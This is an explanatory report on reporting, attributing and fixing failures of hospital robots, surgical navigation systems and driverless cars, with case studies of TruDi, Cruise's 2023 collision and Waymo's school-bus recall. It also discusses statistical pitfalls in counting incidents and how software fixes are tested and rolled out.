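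Court cases reveal other events. Keenan and colleagues reviewed 61 US malpractice cases involving robotic surgery, in which the most common claim was negligent surgery. In one case, a patient's liver tore when a robot's arm reportedly moved by itself, and the patient's side settled for $700,000. In MAUDE, about three-quarters of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues found were of malfunctions. The difference is partly because manufacturers know most about broken parts, while patients' lawyers look for someone who is liable. Relying on only one of these sources gives a distorted idea of why robotic operations go wrong.

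### Robots that the device rules don't cover

US law defines a medical device by its intended purpose, broadly to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or otherwise affect the body. A robot that carries linen has no such purpose, and one that carries medicine probably doesn't either. In the hypothetical hospital, nobody would have had to report the late antibiotic to FDA, probably even if the patient had died.

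Other rules cover only some of the people near a robot. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. If a robot crushed a porter against a wall and he was admitted to hospital, his employer would have to report it. The rule doesn't apply to patients or visitors. Some states require hospitals to report certain kinds of serious harm to patients, but those reports don't have to go to the robot's manufacturer.

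Companies that make or sell consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard, normally within 24 hours of learning about them. This rule could cover a humanoid robot for the home, but generally won't cover one that only businesses can buy.

An incident involving a humanoid robot in a public street can therefore fall outside all of these rules. The woman in Macau was a passer-by, not a patient, employee or customer.

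### Driverless cars and the Cruise collision

The rules for driverless cars leave less to judgement. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The duty depends on whether the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company must report a qualifying crash even if it is sure that another driver was to blame. A similar rule for surgical robots might require a report whenever a patient was seriously injured during a robotic operation, whatever the surgeon thought the cause was.

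NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, or the car hits a pedestrian. They report less serious crashes monthly and can leave out minor ones if the property damage is probably $1,000 or less. This exemption reduces paperwork, but it also excludes some minor crashes that could have given early warning of worse ones. Researchers can't directly compare the number of reports before and after the change.

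A clear duty to report doesn't guarantee a complete report. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, its fallback after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's written report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. In meetings with regulators the next day, its staff tried to show a video of the whole event, but connection problems interfered with some of the showings. The staff didn't point out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, but Cruise disputed this. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

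A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate mainly blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, not a plan to deceive them. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The omission became known within weeks because there was a video and several agencies were asking about the crash. Reports on surgical robots get less of this scrutiny. The manufacturer often writes the report and examines the robot, and the FDA may have no independent recording to check the report against.

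### Europe's duty to report AI incidents

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, explain that the deadline is ten days for a death, two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for other serious incidents. They add that the definition of a serious incident is based mainly on harm that has already happened. If a robot swerves and misses a patient by a few centimetres, the company does not have to report it under Article 73.

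The duty has little practical effect until the EU's rules on high-risk AI begin. In July 2026, the EU postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices.

For medical devices, Article 73 requires companies to report only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination between patients. They report injuries under the EU's medical device rules instead, generally within 15 days, or ten if a patient dies. This avoids duplicate reports, but a future database of AI incidents could contain very few injuries from surgical robots as a result. A hospital delivery robot is not normally a medical device, and if its AI doesn't count as high-risk either, neither reporting duty applies.

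### Confidential reports of near misses

American aviation has a confidential reporting system that collects near misses that mandatory rules leave out. NASA has run it since 1976 for the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others describe what went wrong, including their own mistakes, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally won't penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

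The arrangement works partly because NASA doesn't regulate pilots and can't punish them. But the reports can't show how common a problem is, because some people report more readily than others, and a pilot who expects a penalty has an extra reason to file a report.

Sidhu and colleagues say that AI has no widely adopted near-miss system of this kind. The public AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and includes events that almost caused harm. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents through the news. News coverage favours dramatic events, so a humanoid that frightens a woman in the street is much more likely to appear in the OECD's monitor than a delivery robot that waits behind a bed.

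The closest hospital counterpart to the aviation system is a patient safety organisation, which collects confidential reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. US law generally prevents lawyers from using those reports in malpractice cases. ECRI, a non-profit that runs one of these organisations, expanded its network in 2026 to include AI errors. Such an organisation could accept a report about a delivery robot even though the robot isn't a medical device. But confidentiality keeps the details from the public, and the manufacturer may never hear about a fault.

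Someone also has to think the event is worth reporting. The porter who pushed the stranded robots aside in the hypothetical hospital may have seen them as just another obstruction in a busy corridor.

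## How can investigators tell what caused the harm?

After someone reports an event, investigators still have to work out which component, person, decision or condition contributed to the harm. This step, called attribution, can fail even when there are many reports. The FDA has received more than 100 reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, and two patients have sued over strokes, but nobody has publicly established whether the system's AI played any part.

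### The TruDi reports

The sinuses lie close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. TruDi shows the surgeon where an instrument is on a scan of the patient's head. It went on sale in 2018, according to India Med Today's *Acclarent launches ENT navigation technology powered by AI*. In 2021 Acclarent, the Johnson & Johnson company that sold it, announced new machine-learning software. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

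Reuters counted the reports that FDA received before and after that change:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About 3 years | About 4 years, to November 2025 |
| Reports | 8 | At least 100 |
| Reports per year | 2.7 | 25 |
| Injuries | 1 | At least 10 |

The FDA has not confirmed these reports. They describe one patient whose brain fluid leaked from the nose, another whose surgeon punctured the base of the skull, and two who had strokes after damage to a major artery. In most of the injuries, TruDi had allegedly given the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument.

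### What else could multiply the reports by nine

Reports per year rose about ninefold, which is a good reason to investigate but not enough to blame the AI. The number of reports is a product of four things:

reports = operations × events per operation × share of events reported × reports per reported event

Only the number of events per operation measures safety. Suppose surgeons did three times as many TruDi operations a year, the share of events reported doubled, and each reported event produced an average of 1.5 reports instead of one. Yearly reports would then rise ninefold (3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9), which would account for the whole increase without TruDi becoming more dangerous.

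Those numbers are invented, but all three changes are plausible. A new product usually starts with few users, and hospitals postponed many non-urgent operations during the 2020 pandemic, which would have kept the early count low. Recalls and publicity may have made staff and the manufacturer more willing to report. Reuters notes that the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

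Chance is a weaker explanation for the increase in reports. If the reports were independent of one another, the 95% interval for the increase would run from about 4.5 to 22 times. Chance is harder to rule out for the injuries, because there was only one in the earlier period. If yearly use had tripled and the risk per operation had stayed the same, 11 injuries would still split as unevenly as one before and ten after about a third of the time.

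The date separating the two periods is also unclear. Reuters dates the AI from a company post in October 2021, but PR Newswire (2022) carried the launch announcement the following January. Some of the "after" reports may therefore concern systems without the AI.

### Other faults in the same years

TruDi can show an instrument's tip in the right place only if the manufacturer has calibrated the instrument correctly, which it sometimes had not. RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020), a copy of an FDA record, describes a recall of 14 suction instruments in March 2019, more than two years before Acclarent introduced the AI. Acclarent began a larger recall in November 2021, about a month after announcing the AI. According to RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), this recall covered 1,543 suction instruments, and a surgeon who did not notice the error could have damaged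 the carotid artery. RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-2507-2024* (2024) lists another 265 units with the same kind of fault.

A surgeon using one of these instruments could have seen a wrong position on the screen even though the AI was working correctly, and a report of the problem would still have appeared in the "after" column.

FDA attributed one recall of the TruDi Navigation System to a software design change (*Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System*, 2023). Version 2.3.1 of the software showed the tip of a curette, a scraping tool, in the wrong place. This is the best public evidence that an update made TruDi less accurate, but the recall notice does not mention AI, and ordinary code can cause the same error.

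The case against the AI features also has a gap. They are described as recognising anatomy and suggesting paths, but the system locates the instrument with an emitter pad and a tracker on the patient. Software that drew a sinus wall in the wrong place could mislead a surgeon. But if the instrument itself appeared in the wrong place, investigators should first check the tracking, the calibration and the matching of the scan to the patient's head.

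Searching the reports for mentions of software doesn't help much either. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices in FDA's list of AI products, and only 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may also involve software faults, since a nurse who sees a wrong image on a screen may not know what caused it. A complaint about an algorithm also doesn't prove that the algorithm failed. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the rest to the way data appeared on the screen. Medtronic was judging its own product, and outsiders can't check its conclusion because it declined to explain every case in full.

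### The data that would decide it

To find out whether the AI made TruDi more dangerous, investigators would need the number of TruDi operations each month, the software version used in each, and whether the surgeon had the AI features switched on. They would also need a list of injuries, collected by the same rules throughout and with duplicates removed. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, is best placed to supply some of this data. Sales figures for suction instruments would also help investigators estimate the number of operations, because each instrument lasts for a limited number of uses (30 cleaning cycles for those in the 2019 recall).

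Hospitals rarely install an update on the same day, so investigators can compare those that have updated with those that haven't. If injuries per operation rose at each hospital after its own update but stayed level in the same months at hospitals still using the old version, publicity and growing sales could not easily explain the rise. The updated hospitals might treat harder cases, so investigators should compare changes in each hospital's injury rate rather than the rates themselves. They would also have to separate the AI's effect from the effects of everything else in the update. *K231862* (2023) shows that the FDA cleared a third version of TruDi in July 2023, so the "after" period covers several releases.

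The comparison would need many operations. Suppose serious injuries affected one patient in 1,000 without the AI and two in 1,000 with it. Investigators would need about 23,500 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Two strokes in court

Even a proven rise in the injury rate would not show what caused a particular patient's stroke. Two patients are trying to show this in Texas lawsuits. Erin Ralph had sinus surgery in June 2022, and her suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery. A clot formed and she had a stroke. Donna Fernihough had a similar operation in May 2023. Her suit alleges that a carotid artery burst and that she had a stroke the same day. It also alleges that Acclarent rushed the AI to market, aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of it, and ignored the surgeon's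 warning that the AI had unresolved problems.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. It says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the allegations, partly because a court order keeps some of the supporting records secret.

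Some of the claims on each side are hard to interpret. An accuracy of 80% could mean that the software makes serious errors in one patient in five, or that its outlines overlap with an expert's by 80%, which might be harmless. The FDA (2020) addressed a clearance letter to Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, at Acclarent's office, which fits Acclarent's account of who made TruDi. Acclarent applied for clearance of the third version, but that came after both operations.

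The same surgeon performed both operations, so investigators can't use these two cases to separate the effect of the system from that of his technique, his patients or the way he set the system up. This isn't evidence that he was at fault. He had also been a paid consultant to Acclarent, so he probably knew the product well but had a financial tie to it.

Ralph tried to investigate before suing. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024) lists the three explanations Ralph was considering: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, or a defective navigation system. Her lawyer told the court that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", and that the monitoring company thought everything had worked properly. One would expect the surgeon to be surprised whether the navigation screen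 was wrong or he misread a correct one.

She asked to question Acclarent under oath and see its documents on the AI. A trial judge agreed, but the appeals court overruled him in June 2024 because she had not shown why the benefit of doing this before a lawsuit outweighed the burden on the company. The deadline for suing was two weeks away, and Acclarent had offered a sworn statement naming the AI's supplier. Under the ruling, she would have to sue first and look for the cause afterwards.

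Lawsuits can eventually produce evidence that incident reports don't contain. On 21 September 2026, another Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute over blacked-out parts of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic article *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة*. The court ruled on access to the documents and did not find that Acclarent or its AI had caused an injury. If the documents include test results for the AI, they could matter more than the hundred reports. But they may stay confidential, and a settlement could end either case before a court decides what happened.

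A verdict for a manufacturer does not establish that its robot worked, because a defendant can win when the patient fails to prove a fault. In the robotic surgery cases that Keenan and colleagues reviewed, defendants won 77.8% of the verdicts from 2014 to 2021.

### Reconstructing a single event

If a surgeon cuts an artery while a navigation system shows the instrument at a safe distance from it, the hospital should first preserve the evidence. Staff should take the system out of use, copy its logs and screen recordings, note the software version and settings, and block automatic updates. They should also set aside the instrument, since cleaning and reusing it could change its calibration.

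The investigators then build a timeline from the navigation log, the patient monitors and the staff's accounts. They have to check whether the clocks agree. If the monitor's clock runs 40 seconds ahead of the navigation system's, a monitor warning that came just before the cut will seem to have come after it.

Next, they load the patient's scan and the recorded tracking data into the same software version. If the error reappears, they can repeat the replay with one factor changed at a time:

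| Factor changed | What it suggests if the error disappears |
|---|---|
| A correctly calibrated instrument | The instrument's calibration contributed |
| A fresh match between scan and head | The original matching contributed |
| AI features off | The AI contributed |
| Previous software version | Something in the update contributed |

To check the instrument and the matching of the scan to the head, investigators would need a physical model of the head as well as the recording. Ordinary accuracy tests are no substitute, because during an operation the patient tracker can slip or the scan can match the head badly. Innolitics lists an error of 0.55 mm for TruDi's third version, well within its 2 mm specification, but that was measured on a test bench.

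Investigators may find more than one change that would have prevented the harm. Suppose the correct path passes 2 mm from the artery, the AI draws it 1 mm too close, and bad calibration puts the instrument another 1.5 mm off in the same direction. The AI's error alone would leave 1 mm to spare, and the calibration error alone would leave 0.5 mm. Together they put the instrument 0.5 mm into the artery. Correcting either error would have kept the instrument out of the artery, so it makes no sense to ask which was the real cause, and the hospital should fix both.

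The recording can't show what the surgeon would have done if the display had been correct, a limit that also applies to replayed disengagements in self-driving cars. Investigators can conclude that the picture would have been right, but they can only infer that the artery would not have been damaged. If the error doesn't reappear in the replay, the cause may be something nobody recorded.

Investigators should also examine the surgeon's training and workload. Keenan and colleagues cite estimates that surgeons need about 91 robotic hysterectomies to master the operation, and 150 to 250 robotic prostate removals to become proficient. Robotic surgery scores lower than keyhole surgery on a standard workload questionnaire (32.4 against 45.6), but surgeons who switch to a robot without structured training face a heavier mental load. Interruptions such as instrument changes and system restarts are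 associated with more errors. Because workload varies in these ways, an average score is a poor guide to one surgeon's workload on a particular day. Investigators should ask how many times the surgeon had used this version of the robot and what else was happening in the room.

One good test is to show other surgeons the screen recording without telling them how the operation ended. If most would also have continued, retraining one surgeon is unlikely to prevent the next injury.

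### A flight recorder for robots

Finding the cause depends on someone having kept the robot's data. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store what the robot sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state. Investigators could then find out what the robot did and why. They called the recorder "ethical" because they thought no one could be held responsible without it.

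*Robot Accident Investigation* (2021), by Winfield and several colleagues, proposes a procedure modelled on air and rail investigations. It works through a fictional accident in which an elderly woman collapses at home and her care robot fails to call for help. The robot's log might show that it never detected the fall, or that it detected the fall but couldn't get a connection. The log wouldn't show that a relative had moved the furniture the day before, so investigators also have to interview people. A 2022 draft standard for social robots specifies a common format for the logs, which would let an outside investigator read them without the manufacturer's software.

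The proposal is convincing for delivery robots, which already keep logs of some kind. In the hypothetical hospital, the engineers used stored camera images to rule out the Wi-Fi and the battery. But a recorder would help less with learned software unless it also identified exactly which model was running. The log could show that the robot mistook a bed draped with a blanket for a person. To learn whether the blanket caused the mistake, engineers would have to run the same model on the same image with the blanket edited out.

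Recording in a hospital also raises concerns that recording in an aircraft does not. Cameras capture patients, many of whom never agreed to it, and staff may fear that managers will use the recordings to discipline them. If only the manufacturer can read the data, an injured patient is in much the same position as Ralph was before she sued. Asharq Al-Awsat recommends that hospitals record the software version, its output and how the medical team responded, and that their purchase contracts require manufacturers to cooperate with investigations. A hospital can negotiate that requirement far more easily before it buys a robot than after an accident.

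### The nearest human

Investigators who lack good records may just blame whoever was at the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, an operator who had little control over the technology takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

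One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the emphasis on those mistakes obscured the role of automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at this kind of flying. She chose her cases to illustrate her argument, so they show how blame can be misplaced but not how often it is.

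A recent accident in China fits her account only in part. On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten class was watching a robot perform at a science museum in Xiangyang. According to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*, the family said the robot suddenly moved forward and kicked a girl in the face. A museum official said the person operating the robot by remote control had misjudged the safe distance and operated it wrongly. The operator worked for a separate company, Hefei Anda Exhibition Technology.

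As Elish would predict, the official blamed the nearest human, who worked for an outside contractor. But her argument is about people with little control, and a remote operator may have had a lot. If he sent the command that made the robot kick, the museum's explanation is accurate, though it may be incomplete. On many robots with legs, the operator picks a movement and software works out the steps, including any extra ones needed to keep balance. Investigators could tell whether the robot did what he asked from a log of his commands and its movements.

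Even if the operator clearly made a mistake, investigators would still have other causes to examine. Five-year-olds were standing within reach of a machine that could kick, and apparently nothing would stop it when a child was too close. The museum, the company and the kindergarten could each have prevented that. Although the operator had been blamed, these organizations and the family had not agreed on compensation more than nine months later, and the company said the parties were still discussing how to divide responsibility.

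Elish's argument is also a reason to be cautious about court records. Keenan and colleagues conclude that most malpractice claims over robotic surgery concern human error, not malfunctioning devices. That may be true, but patients can sue a surgeon without seeing the robot's software, so claims would lean toward human error whatever the cause. Surgeons don't always get all the blame, though. The patients in the TruDi suits blame the company. In another case, a woman died of an undetected bowel leak after a robotic hysterectomy, and the verdict assigned 40% of the fault to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital.

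### Harms with no single event

Investigators may be unable to tell whether robots caused a particular harm, even when robots have made that kind of harm more common. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's robots deliver 1,000 urgent doses of antibiotics a month and 3% arrive late, compared with 2% when porters delivered them. The robots therefore add ten late doses a month, raising the total from 20 to 30. Each of the 30 has a believable explanation, such as a busy lift or a slow pharmacy, but porters met those problems too. If the robots never prevent delays, each late dose has about a one in three chance of being due to them, and studying a single delivery more closely may not improve that estimate.

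Investigators can detect the extra ten only by making a comparison. The hospital could introduce robots on a few wards at a time, in random order, and compare delivery times on wards with and without them in the same weeks. It would have to time every urgent dose from order to arrival, whether a robot or a person carried it, because the robots' logs would miss the doses that staff gave up waiting for and fetched themselves.

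A real example is the LACC trial (2018), mentioned by Keenan and colleagues, which randomly assigned women with early cervical cancer to open or minimally invasive surgery. After four and a half years, 96.5% of the open-surgery group were alive and free of the disease, compared with 86% of the minimally invasive group. No surgeon could have discovered this from one patient, because cancer sometimes returns after either operation. Most of the minimally invasive operations used hand-held instruments rather than robots, so the trial can't show how much, if anything, the robot contributed. The trial still changed practice, and lawyers reviewed operations done before the results came out.

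Lost skills are harder to detect because the harm may appear only when people work without the machine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The software was not a robot, but people who rely on robots could lose skills in the same way.

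The drop may mean that the doctors had come to rely on the AI. But this is a before-and-after comparison, like the TruDi counts, and the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones. Doctors at similar centres that had not yet bought the AI would have been a useful comparison group. A hospital about to install robots can still set one up by testing how well staff do the work by hand, both on wards that will get the robots and on wards that won't, and repeating the test a year later.

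## How quickly can a failure be fixed, and how is the fix checked?

A careful comparison between wards can take a year, and the robots usually keep working in the meantime. A hospital can reduce the danger within an hour, before anyone knows the cause. A lasting repair takes longer and needs more checking because it can introduce new faults.

Suppose one of the hypothetical hospital's delivery robots clips a drip stand, the thin wheeled pole that holds an infusion bag, and almost pulls the tube out of a patient's arm. A good response has eight steps:

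| Step | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Contain the hazard | Halves the speed limit for all 20 robots and closes that ward to them |
| Preserve the evidence | Copies the robot's images, logs and settings, and notes the software version |
| Reproduce the failure | Runs the images through the same version, then puts a drip stand in front of an empty robot |
| Change the system | Retrains the software with pictures of drip stands |
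| Rerun old tests | Checks that the new version still copes with everything the old one did |
| Release to a few machines | Installs the new version on two robots |
| Watch | Compares their near misses and hard braking with those of the other 18 |
| Extend or roll back | Installs the new version on all 20, or puts the old one back on the two |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that stopping a robot immediately to contain a hazard can itself be dangerous when the robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching someone. A rehabilitation robot holding up a patient's leg has to lower the leg before it stops, while a delivery robot can usually stop at once.

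The team copies the evidence before it repairs anything, because an update can erase the version that failed. It also needs to know how often the failure happens in tests. If the robot hits the drip stand in eight of 20 attempts with the old software and in none of 20 with the new software, the fix probably works. If the old software fails only once in 20 attempts on average, it has a 36% chance of completing 20 attempts without a failure, so 20 successful attempts with the new software would be little evidence that the fix works.

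### Rules and retraining

A hospital can apply a rule, such as a speed limit or a closed corridor, to one ward. Anyone can read the rule, and staff can lift it the next day. It may have side effects, such as delayed deliveries or crowding on the detour, but they are fairly easy to predict.

Waymo used rules of this kind as a first response to two faults in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. By 20 April, Waymo had tightened the weather limits and updated the maps on every affected car, while it was still developing a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026). The other fault could send a car into a closed motorway construction zone at speed. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it could change the software, since a car that stays off the motorway can't enter a construction zone there.

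But a rule covers only the hazard its author had in mind. A limit based on the weather forecast, for example, won't keep a car off a street flooded by a burst water main on a sunny day.

The effects of retraining are harder to contain. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, many of which it uses for every scene. Training on drip stands adjusts weights that also help the robot recognise crutches, door frames and people's legs. Engineers can reduce the damage by mixing the new pictures with old ones, but they can't tell what else has changed by reading the weights, so they have to test the network.

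### How human corrections become training data

When an attendant takes over from a robot, the robot can record its camera images together with the attendant's commands. Engineers then train the software on these pairs so that it learns to make similar movements when it receives similar images. They can also mark what the robot did in the seconds before the takeover as behaviour to avoid.

Corrections start in situations caused by the robot's own mistakes, so they provide examples of recovery that ordinary demonstrations lack. A skilled person demonstrating a delivery, for instance, never gets wedged against a drip stand, so the recordings don't show how to get out.

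In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published a test of this approach, *A VLA That Learns From Experience*. (VLA stands for vision-language-action, a type of learned policy.) Robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes, and a person took over by remote control when something went wrong. A second model estimated whether each action by the robot had brought the task closer to success than expected. The company then labelled the actions as good or bad, counting the human corrections as good, and retrained the policy on both kinds.

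On some of the hardest tasks, the retrained policy more than doubled its completions per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. The robots also learned from their own unaided attempts, so the result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed. The main figures cover only tasks the robots had practised, so they don't show whether the policy got worse at anything else.

### Old tests, small releases and the way back

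A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. This can happen even when the average score improves. Suppose a hospital delivery robot's old software handles 9,900 of 10,000 recorded scenes correctly and the new software handles 9,930. The new version might have fixed 80 scenes and broken 50. Engineers should look at the 50 one by one, because a scene with a patient on the floor matters more than one with a misplaced chair. They should also add each new failure in the hospital to the test set, so that they notice if a later version brings it back.

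Testing each part separately isn't enough. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) warn in *EmbodiedGovBench* that an upgrade to one component can silently break a longer chain of tasks. For example, a new lift-calling program might work on its own but report "door open" a second earlier than the driving software expects. The paper proposes measuring how many task chains still work after an upgrade and how often operators have to return to the previous version. It doesn't show how common the problem is in hospitals.

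A limited release then exposes fewer people to whatever the tests missed, but it is also less likely to reveal it. Suppose the new software has a fault that appears once in 2,000 trips. Two robots together make about 700 trips a week, so the fault has a 30% chance of appearing at least once in a week. All 20 robots would make 7,000 trips in the same time and almost certainly reveal the fault, but it would probably happen three or four times. To have a 95% chance of seeing it with two robots, the hospital would have to run them for about 60 days.

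A limited release should last longer if the hospital wants to catch rarer faults. Near misses and runtime failure detectors may give an earlier warning, but probably not if the two updated robots work only on the quietest ward.

A manufacturer can roll back an update only if it has kept the old version and that version still works with the current maps, fleet software and hardware. Rolling back also brings back the old version's faults. If the update included a security patch, like the one for the TUG delivery robots, a rollback would bring back the vulnerability. Manufacturers can make the decision to roll back easier by releasing urgent security patches separately from changes in driving behaviour.

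### Waymo's cars and the school buses

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces this to a software update.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, and a test of the new prediction method alone might have missed it.

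| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release with the fault |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the release across much of its fleet |
| 22 September | First known violation, which Waymo's own monitoring picked up |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release a fix ahead of schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
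| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 driving systems |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote worker gives a wrong answer |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

After the first known violation, Waymo took 38 days to decide to release a fix and another 18 to update every car. By the time of the recall, the cars had been running the new software for more than three weeks, so the recall did not change how they drove, but it put the fault, the cause and the dates on public record.

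Violations continued after the staged release began. On 5 November, the day the installation started, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place. By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after that letter, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

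The district's conclusion that the updates weren't working was a reasonable reading of the letter, but some of the five cars may still have had the old software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* places all 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, before the installation finished. Releasing a fix gradually is sensible when the fix might be dangerous, but it keeps cars with a known fault on the road for longer.

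A rule against driving while children travel to and from school could have covered that gap, and the district asked Waymo to adopt one. Waymo had identified the cause by 30 October, and a pause during those hours from then until 17 November would probably have prevented the five violations. Waymo refused a request of this kind at a meeting in November and initially rejected the view that its cars were a threat to students, a district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fix sufficient. In Waymo's defense, nobody had been hit, and human drivers often pass school buses too. Waymo accepted similar restrictions for floods and construction zones the following year.

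Violations continued after every car had the fix. Austin's total had reached 24 violations by mid-January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Three of the new violations came in December, after Waymo had filed the recall. Waymo had also worked with the district to try to improve the cars' behaviour. School Transportation News describes a four-hour test with two Waymo cars and seven school buses, after which the district recorded two or three more violations.

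These counts are too small to show how much the fix helped. Before mid-November, Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week. The next five came over roughly five school weeks. At the old rate, seven or eight would be expected in that time, and five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A better measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

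The violations may also have had more than one cause. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault that led to its recall, so at least seven of the first 19 violations in Austin are missing from its count. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, which suggests that some came before the August update.

The best-documented violation after the fix had a different cause, at least in part. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, gives preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and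 the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The November fix may have worked as intended that morning, since the car stopped and waited. The car still broke the law because the decision had passed to a remote worker, who gave the wrong answer. Engineers who looked only at the software's priorities would have missed this. They would also need to know what the worker could see, how long the worker had to answer, and why one answer was enough to override flashing red lights. If a company used such answers as training data without checking them, it would teach the software the same mistake.

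The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these findings in March. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that a Waymo car passed another Austin bus later that month while children were boarding, and that the NTSB added the event to its investigation.

NHTSA's inquiry of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles and has not yet reached a conclusion. The regulator said that most of the incidents it was examining happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). But in Austin's figures up to January, 19 of 24 violations happened before the installation was finished, so NHTSA must be counting a different set of incidents.

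Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and some violations, including the first known one, don't lead to a citation.

NHTSA's information request also shows what evidence an investigator needs for a case like this. The agency asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, details of any involvement by remote workers, and the exact software version. It also asked for a reconstruction of the path the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for others. Those predictions could show that the software had calculated that the car was in the way, which video of the car driving past a bus would not show. A hospital investigating a robot should ask for the same kinds of records.

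### One update, thousands of machines

The school bus fault affected all 3,067 driving systems that Waymo recalled. Every machine in a fleet runs a copy of the same software, so thousands of them can start making the same new mistake in the same month, which doesn't happen with human drivers.

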